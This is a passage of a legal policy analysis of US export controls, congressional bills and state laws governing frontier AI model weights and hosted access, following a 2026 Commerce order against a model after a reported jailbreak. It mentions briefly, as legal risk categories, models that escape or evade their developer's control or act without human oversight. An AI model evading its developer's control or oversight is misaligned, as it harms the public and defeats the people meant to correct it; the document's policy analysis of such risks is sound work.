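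It still fits the letter poorly. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models as a whole, without naming a category of answers or the controlled items that the models would help someone develop or use. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal argument therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

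Harvard Law Review also suggests that the regulations might not have applied to Anthropic because they exclude software that is already widely disseminated. This argument would be awkward for Anthropic to make alongside the main one, because if using a hosted model does not transfer it to the customer, letting hundreds of millions of people use it does not publish it either.

The regulations and BIS's past practice favour the view that ordinary hosted access is not an export. The government has a plausible case for controlling some answers, but a much weaker one for requiring a licence for every foreign user.

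### Why weights are a better fit

Most of these difficulties disappear if the government controls the weights instead of access to the running model. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Anthropic would be sending the model abroad if it copied Fable 5's weights to a server in Singapore, and giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco direct access to the files would probably be a release.

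The department would have been on firmer legal ground with a letter that covered only those acts, but that letter would not have affected people using Fable 5 over the internet, so it would have done nothing about the jailbreak. The government chose the more doubtful legal theory because the danger it described came from what users could get the model to do.

A letter about weights would still have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that it could keep some of the researchers needed to fix a security problem from working on it, and in the long term make it much harder for American laboratories to recruit from abroad. The 26 June exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff relieved the company of the same difficulty.

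The dispute over the 2018 act's procedure would also remain, as would the mismatch between section 744.22 and a worldwide requirement. BIS could address the mismatch by adding the models to the control list. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the list, once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it. With a public entry instead of a private letter to Anthropic, every developer could see which models need a licence.

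### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, IEEPA, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which IEEPA does not let the president restrict. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

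Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether hosted access is an export, whether the department had to follow the 2018 act's process, or whether section 744.22 could support a worldwide requirement.

The episode shows that the government can take a closed-weight model off the market within hours, even when its legal argument is doubtful. Anthropic said publicly that the order was disproportionate, but obeyed it the same evening. A company that defies such an order risks criminal penalties, and a lawsuit could easily last longer than the 18 days Anthropic took to negotiate a solution. A developer facing a permanent ban would have more reason to go to court.

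### The executive order and the voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that appeared to rule out licensing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

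One section of the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing new models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is fair as a political criticism, but legally the clause limits only what that section authorises, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore follow the order's wording and still use export controls.

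The arrangement has since become less voluntary in practice. OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. Later that month Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, which reasonably describes how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI. But the threat behind it relies on the same reading of export law, which no court has reviewed.

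Officials presented the completed framework to companies on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so companies outside the process could not see how the government would apply it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would strengthen the position of closed models.

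The executive order defines covered models by their cyber abilities and does not exclude open-weight ones, but the August framework does. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models later (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

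For now, the government asks a company to submit a powerful model for review if it plans to sell access, but not if it plans to publish the weights. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a company can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Extending this request to open-weight models would help with American developers, but less with Chinese ones, which have little reason to volunteer for a US government review. The administration has considered separate measures for Chinese models, including making American companies that host them guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

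The June letter would have been much less useful against an open-weight model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the weights were on servers that it or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world could have downloaded copies before the letter arrived three days later, and the weights would probably have fallen outside the export regulations as published technology. To prevent that, BIS would have had to act before publication, which it did not try to do in 2026.

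## The view that Congress must pass a new law

People who want a new statute argue that existing law has gaps that the executive cannot properly fill on its own. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the June 2026 order at least plausible, but concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Mark and Scher (2025) go further in *Governing AI R&D*, arguing that no federal agency has the power to restrict the publication of weights and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly.

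Advocates of a statute point to five gaps:

- Published weights fall outside the export regulations.
- A transfer between two Americans at home is not an export.
- No general law tells developers how well they must protect their weights from thieves.
- Courts may reject a broad reading of the export statute.
- Officials can restrict one company's models without a published standard or an independent hearing.

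### Published weights

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An owner can meet this test by placing the material in a public library, handing it out at an open conference or posting it on a public website. A developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face for anyone to download and share therefore takes them outside the regulations. The regulations still apply if the developer gives the weights only to selected partners who promise to keep them secret.

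If BIS controlled a model's weights, the developer would need a licence to send them to an engineer in Shanghai, but would not need one to publish them for everyone, including that engineer.

One reply is that the published exclusion is a regulation, and the Commerce Department has narrowed it before. Some published encryption software is still subject to export controls. So are certain files for making guns, even when posted online, if a user can load them straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* suggests that officials can adapt to AI, since they adapted to encryption and 3D printing.

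Gun files are a useful comparison because, like weights, they are mainly instructions for a machine. The department could write a similar exception for the weights of the most capable models. The 2018 export act is probably broad enough to allow this, since it defines exports to include transmission out of the United States "in any manner". The department would not have to ask for public comments, because the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking requirements. However, the president must notify two congressional committees in advance and explain the change.

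The gun precedent has limits. A federal court blocked the transfer of the gun files to Commerce Department control in March 2020, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that the transfer could proceed after a higher court lifted the injunction. The states had sued to keep the files under the State Department's stricter rules, so the case did not settle whether Commerce may restrict publication. The gun exception also applies to files with one obvious use, while people use a frontier model's weights for many lawful purposes. Requiring a licence to publish weights would affect far more people and could run into constitutional limits on prior restraint.

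The department could therefore try to close this gap without Congress, but it would be taking a serious legal risk.

### Transfers between Americans

Suppose a frontier developer in California sells a copy of its closed weights to a start-up in Texas that has poor security and only American staff. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, the sale is not an export, because the weights stay in the country and no foreign person receives them. The June letter also covered "in-country transfers", but in export law that term means a change of user or use within a foreign country.

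BIS can't solve this by amending its regulations, because the definition is in the act. For the same reason, it can't require a licence to train a model or to use one internally with American staff.

The gap also affects foreign open-weight models used in the United States. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants Congress to require safety reviews for both open and closed models and to ban models that fail. He expects the government to enforce the ban through cloud companies and websites such as Hugging Face. BIS could not enforce such a ban under the export act, since nothing leaves the country.

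Other existing powers cover only part of what is needed. A developer can avoid contract conditions by turning down government work. Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act a poor fit because Congress designed it to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them. They add that advanced chips might count as a scarce material under the act, but weights would not, since anyone who has them can copy them.

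In practice the gap is smaller than the Texas example suggests, because many AI companies employ foreign nationals, which would trigger the deemed-export rules. A government worried only about China might also accept sales between American companies, but a Chinese intelligence service could then steal the weights from whichever buyer protected them worst.

### Security against theft

Federal law already punishes people who steal weights. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a company's computers. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Neither law requires a developer to secure its weights to a stated level.

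Trade-secret law gives developers a reason to secure their model weights, because it protects information only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. But no government official reviews those measures in advance, and measures that are reasonable against a departing employee may be useless against a foreign intelligence service.

The argument for a legal duty to secure model weights is that a theft could harm many people besides the developer, and a company has little reason to count that harm when deciding how much to spend on security. Developers do have their own reason to protect the weights, which cost them a great deal to create. Mark and Scher compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where a company must build in features that prevent accidents before it can operate a reactor. For AI, they suggest isolating systems from outside networks and preventing exfiltration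 (copying data out without permission).

BIS could impose something similar on most frontier developers without a new statute. If it put weights back on the control list, it could make good security a condition of letting foreign employees work with them. Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use technology control plans for this purpose. Just Security recommends such plans for AI laboratories to stop foreign employees from obtaining controlled information through internal models. The plans include staff screening, detailed logs, physical security and regular audits, which would also make weights harder to steal.

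This approach is weak because the duty would depend on whom a company hires. A developer could avoid it by keeping foreign nationals away from the weights, which would do little to stop hackers. A statute could instead apply the same duty to every frontier developer. The statute would work better if Congress set the general level of protection and let an agency specify the measures, because attack methods change faster than legislation.

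### Whether courts would accept a broad control

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of major economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted that power. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had required coal plants to produce less electricity or subsidise cleaner sources, under a law that let it choose the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that this phrase was not clear enough to support a plan that could restructure the energy market.

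Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has reasoned carefully and been consistent. BIS would have trouble showing consistency if it tried to require licenses for hosted access or publication, because it has long treated hosted software as outside its rules and it exempted published weights in 2025.

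Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing frontier models would raise a major question, and note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They are probably right about a general licensing system, but a licence requirement for sending closed weights abroad is much narrower and resembles what BIS has done with other technology for decades.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), has made the reach of the major questions doctrine less certain. Six justices held that the emergency powers act, IEEPA, does not let the president impose tariffs, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. They wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes and that it applied even though tariffs involve foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory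 interpretation. The three dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

The ruling on the text of IEEPA also poses little threat to export controls. The majority objected to reading a power to tax into the word "regulate". But IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports, and the purpose of the 2018 act is to authorise export controls.

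The reasoning of individual justices could still matter. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) applies Gorsuch's approach to the 2018 act. The president has no constitutional power of his own to stop a company from selling civilian products abroad, so a control on them depends entirely on how clearly Congress authorised it. Del Terzo thinks this could endanger sweeping controls on civilian technology, particularly if officials justify them only by "foreign policy".

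He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. After an earlier export law lapsed in 2001, presidents maintained export controls under IEEPA for 17 years, until Congress passed the 2018 act to provide a more specific basis for them. For technology with military uses, the president can also invoke his powers as commander in chief. That argument would help BIS defend a control on weights that could support powerful cyberattacks, but it would help less with a control on all frontier models regardless of their capabilities.

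A company may struggle to challenge these restrictions in court. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. The exemption also complicates the use of *Loper Bright*, because the Court based that decision on the same law. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the 2018 act, but the second claim is hard to win. The government may therefore be able to keep using its existing powers even where their legal basis is weak.

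Agency rules are easier to undo than a law passed by Congress when policy changes, as the suspension of the 2025 control on weights showed. According to Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office found that the suspension was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. Companies that relied on the suspension faced some legal risk, since the government has five years to bring a case.

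The TikTok dispute shows that a clear statute gives the government a much better chance in court but can't make an unwilling president act. After courts blocked the first Trump administration's emergency restrictions on the app, Congress passed a specific law in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing the law in 2025.

### Orders to a single company

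Even if a court upheld an order like the June letter, critics would object to how officials made it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have to rely on private, one-off directives that leave industry and the public uninformed. Other developers can't tell from such an order what would make their own models too dangerous to release.

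OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 raised a similar problem. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the White House approved about 20 organisations to use the model. The list was not public, and other organisations could not apply. OpenAI went along with the arrangement but said it should not become the long-term default. Shortly before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

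A company can appeal an order from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the protection is weak. The bureau's *Appeals and Judicial Review* lets anyone directly harmed by a BIS action appeal to the under secretary within 45 days, and "is informed" letters are not among the listed exceptions. The under secretary runs BIS, has no fixed deadline and makes the final decision. The order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. The commerce secretary signed the June letter himself, so Anthropic would have been asking a subordinate to overrule him.

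These complaints are much older than AI. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, examined an earlier version of the exemption from court review in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991). It found that the Commerce Department often gave exporters minimal and uninformative reasons for refusing a licence. Congress had created the exemption in 1949, partly because it expected export controls to be temporary. The conference recommended repealing the exemption, but Congress included a similar one in the 2018 act.

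The department could fix part of the problem without a new law. It could explain its decisions and publish the important ones, as the conference advised, and it could publish the tests it uses to decide that an AI model is dangerous. But it can't give companies the right to ordinary court review that Congress has withheld, and a later administration could drop any procedure the department adopted voluntarily.

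Supporters of existing law reply that hearings take time, while a dangerous model may require action within hours. That urgency justifies acting before a hearing, but not refusing to hold one afterwards. The conference accepted that the department sometimes had to suspend a licence without warning, and recommended a prompt and full hearing after the suspension. Congress could adopt the same arrangement for frontier models.

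### What only Congress can provide

Only Congress can require licences for transfers between Americans, impose a security duty that does not depend on whom a company employs, and guarantee ordinary court review. A statute would also be a much safer way of restricting the publication of weights than a new exception to the regulations, though it is not strictly necessary. It would remove the objection that Congress never clearly gave BIS this power, but it could not override the First Amendment.

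A statute could also make the government slower. Mark and Scher explain that when an agency issues a major rule, the White House can normally take up to 90 days to review the proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. BIS can skip the comment period under existing law. If Congress gave the job to a new agency without a similar exemption, developers could publish several generations of models before the first rule took effect.

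Writing a fixed threshold into the statute is another risk. If Congress set it at 10^26 operations, developers with more efficient training methods could build equally dangerous models below it, and only another act of Congress could lower it. Congress could let an agency choose the number instead. Mark and Scher explain that a statute must make clear that a policy falls within the agency's power, but need not spell out every detail. Congress could authorise the agency to restrict the publication of weights that pose specified dangers, and require it to review the threshold regularly and publish its reasons.

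## What the proposed and enacted American laws would do about weights

Several bills in Congress would give the federal government clearer power over frontier models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Most would regulate a model's release, whether the developer sells hosted access or publishes the weights. Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model.

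### Where the bills stand

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills they consider serious: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). They had published a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, seven weeks earlier. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since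 revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Beyer said they were still asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

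A bipartisan group of senators was also working on a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. In December, however, Hashim and colleagues described SAFE as the only bipartisan bill, which suggests that the senators had not yet introduced theirs. Anthropic had also been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. A bill from September 2026 instead aims to promote American open models.

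Two other proposals deal with exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act in May 2024, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 without a vote in the full House. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. That bill will also lapse unless the current Congress passes it before ending in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

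The FRONTIER Act appears twice in the table because Trahan's revision changed how it treats state law.

| Proposal | Models covered | Approval before publishing weights? | Who could block a release, and when | Developer's means of review | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act (2024) | AI systems that pose serious national security risks | No, but exports could need a licence | Commerce, by refusing an export licence | Limited, as under the 2018 export act | None |
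| Remote Access Security Act | Controlled items that foreigners use remotely | No | Commerce, for remote access only | Limited, as under the 2018 export act | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10^26 training operations | No, but a report is due by release | Commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal court | Overrides new duties in three areas |
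| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | No | Government, if the model is dangerous | Not reported | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Yes | Government, by withholding approval | Not reported | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government tests and standards come first | Commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Sponsors promise due process | Keeps stronger state laws |
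| Senate draft | Not reported | Not reported | Government, if the model is unsafe | Not reported | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | No | Government, after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | A court decides first | Overrides some state laws |

### The two export bills

The ENFORCE Act would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give the Commerce Department explicit power over exports of certain AI systems. It covered systems that could, for example, make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Eitel thought the administration might not need this stalled bill.

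The bill would have made the most difference in court, where a developer fighting a control on weights could not have argued that Congress never meant export law to cover AI. But it would not have removed the exclusion for published material, so BIS would still have had to write an exception to it for weights and defend that exception against a free-speech challenge.

The Remote Access Security Act is mainly about foreign companies that rent advanced chips over the internet. It could also help the government restrict hosted models, because if Congress expressly extended export controls to remote access, the department would no longer need the June letter's doubtful theory that hosted access is an export. The department would still have to show that the model was an item it could control. The act would not affect published weights, because someone who has downloaded a model can run it without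 remote access.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require of a developer

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Deploying such a model means making it available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing the weights and selling a private copy both count as deployment. If a developer already sells hosted access to a model and later publishes the weights, the bill treats the release as a substantial modification when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

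Before or at the same time as deploying a model, the developer would have to publish a report that included its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It would not have to wait for anyone to approve the report. This duty would apply to developers of any size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the earlier discussion draft covered only those with more than $50 million in revenue. Under that draft, a well-funded start-up with few sales could have published a frontier model without reporting.

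A large developer, meaning one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework would have to cover how the company protects its nonpublic weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. A new under secretary for AI security would set minimum requirements within 180 days. Every frontier developer would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had yet misused them.

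These provisions would provide much of the general security duty that existing law lacks, because they apply whether or not a company employs foreign nationals. But the Texas start-up that bought a copy of a developer's weights would have no duty to protect them, since the bill regulates only companies that train frontier models and the start-up never trained one.

Like other numbers fixed in statute, the compute threshold could become outdated. The under secretary could raise it by regulation but not lower it, even though the bill requires officials to account for improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

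### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the July text contains the main power to stop a release. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

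The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must exist now but the disaster need not be close. This matters for weights because criminals might need months to adapt a published model for a serious attack. If officials had to meet a stricter test and show that an attack was about to happen, they could rarely act before publication.

Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so a developer could also argue that its model's help doesn't count because a Chinese open-weight model already gives the same help. A separate provision supports the opposite reading, because it excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Congress would do well to settle this question, as BIS did for closed weights in its 2025 rule.

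The secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent and would have to explain why in writing. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order.

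A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding on the current facts. The developer could ask a federal court in Washington to review the evidence only after a final order, but it could challenge the constitutionality of the law at any time. The court could cancel the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

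Anthropic had much weaker protection in June. The secretary would have to explain what a developer must do to have an order lifted, and publish final orders with sensitive details removed. But the hearing officer would still work for the secretary, and a developer could lose more than a month of sales before any court looked at the evidence.

The July text would also restrict powers that the executive claims under existing law. Officials who wanted to stop a developer from deploying a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk could use only section 8. A developer could sue to block an order based on any other law, unless that law expressly referred to section 8. The Commerce Department therefore could not use an "is informed" letter for this purpose, but a letter based on a different danger, such as the diversion to foreign military intelligence that the department cited in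 June, might still be allowed.

### Approval, testing and blocking

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on publicity, outside audits and the threat of an emergency order. In the July text, the largest developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety practices. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. Developers may soon have outside auditors even if the Act doesn't pass, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told developers to hire auditors by 31 December.

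The MONITOR Act also uses independent verification organisations but would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The difference between the two bills is much larger for companies that publish weights, because approval is the only one of these safeguards certain to come before the first download. It may be modest for companies that sell hosted access, because the government can order them to switch off a dangerous model.

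The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use also helps address weight theft, because thieves may copy a model that the developer has never released. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also enforce limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.

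The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If this extended to copies that strangers had modified, it might discourage developers from publishing weights more than the licensing rules would, since they could not correct those copies or insure cheaply against them. Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing, because the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately while most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

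The bipartisan Senate draft would have required AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, allowed the government to block the release of unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic's draft would make it harder to block a release. Its harm thresholds are similar to FRONTIER's, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but the risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety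 bill after a safety backlash* that the government would have to prove its case in court before it could block a model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The criticism is fair for hosted models, since the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 within hours without going to court. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in preventing a repeat. The draft compares better with existing law on published weights, because the government's current power to stop publication is so doubtful. A court order would at least be a clear way to stop it, provided the judge ruled before the developer uploaded the files.

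### Foreign open-weight models

The July FRONTIER text defines a frontier developer as any organisation, regardless of nationality, that operates in American interstate or foreign commerce and has trained a large enough model. A Chinese company that posts weights for Americans to download may therefore have to file the same reports as a company in San Francisco. But the penalties are fines, court orders and prison, which pose little threat to a developer with no staff or property in the United States.

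American hosts are easier to reach. An emergency order would bind anyone who knew about it and acted together with the developer. That might include a cloud company that offered a Chinese model under a contract with its developer, but probably not a company that downloaded the weights and ran them itself, because the order restricts the developer's deployment of the model. The order would not be the general ban on hosting that MacCarthy proposed.

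An order would also apply to later versions made by fine-tuning the model and to new models trained largely on its answers, a practice known as distillation. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people working with them, so it still would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that independently distilled an American model.

SAFE would have a similar problem, since an American law can't place government evaluators inside a laboratory in Beijing. MONITOR could make an unlicensed release illegal, but a foreign developer could still publish its weights on a foreign website. The two export bills would not help either.

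### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and the FRONTIER Act borrows much of its language. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model, and publishing the weights counts as a release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't refuse permission to release a model.

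New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have stopped some developers from publishing their weights, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

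Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a particular level of security. A company must explain its precautions and follow its own framework, so the state can enforce little if the company promises little. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that both laws define a critical safety incident as one that involves actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and hid them, the developer might not have to report the theft under state law, while the July FRONTIER text would require a report within 72 hours.

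A state could set stricter security rules, but it could not run its own export controls. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has given export licensing to the federal executive. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that limited state purchases from companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A California law requiring a licence to send weights to China would interfere with federal policy much more directly. States also lack the intelligence agencies and foreign relations that federal officials use to judge a recipient.

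State rules on release within the state raise different problems, including free speech. The July FRONTIER text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Read literally, it would still let a state require specific protections for weights. The three December proposals would let states go further than federal law. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

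### One model under the main bills

Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help, and that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Over the past three years the company has earned $400 million and spent $2 billion on AI, which makes it a large developer under the July FRONTIER text but not one of the very large developers that need a licensed verification organisation.

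Under existing federal law, the company could probably publish its model weights without a licence. SB 53 would require it to publish a report, but not to have a safety framework, because its annual revenue is below $500 million.

Under the July FRONTIER text, the company would have to assess the model under its own framework and publish the results by the time it released the weights. If the company had promised in its framework not to release models with such abilities, releasing the weights would violate the act, with fines of up to $1 million a day. If the framework permitted the release, the company could go ahead unless the secretary issued an emergency order.

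The secretary might not find out in time. Every three months, a large developer must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, so the company's last summary might have described the model. If it did not, the public report could be the first warning, and it might appear at the same time as the download link. An order issued later that day could stop the company and its partners from distributing the model, but it would not bind anyone else who already had a copy.

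If the secretary acted in time, the company would have to wait. Suppose it received a provisional order on 1 March and asked for a hearing on 11 March, the last possible day. The secretary would have until 10 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, so the secretary would have five days after that deadline to replace it with a final order, which the company could then challenge in court.

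Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to apply for approval and keep the weights private in the meantime. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before the company's own engineers could use it, and the secretary could forbid publication. But if the company finished the model during the first 18 months, the government would have little more than its emergency powers. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then need to persuade a judge. The company would have a strong counterargument if the model's most likely use was to help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

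## Whether free-speech law would allow limits on publishing weights

Even if Congress explicitly let BIS require licenses for publishing weights, a court could strike the law down under the First Amendment, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Judges are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. According to Harvard Law Review, the export regulations' exclusion for published material and IEEPA's protection for informational materials both write First Amendment values into those laws. Congress could repeal either provision by statute, but the First Amendment would still apply.

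### Prior restraint and the levels of scrutiny

A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as a court order forbidding a newspaper to print an article, from an administrative one, in which people need a licence to publish.

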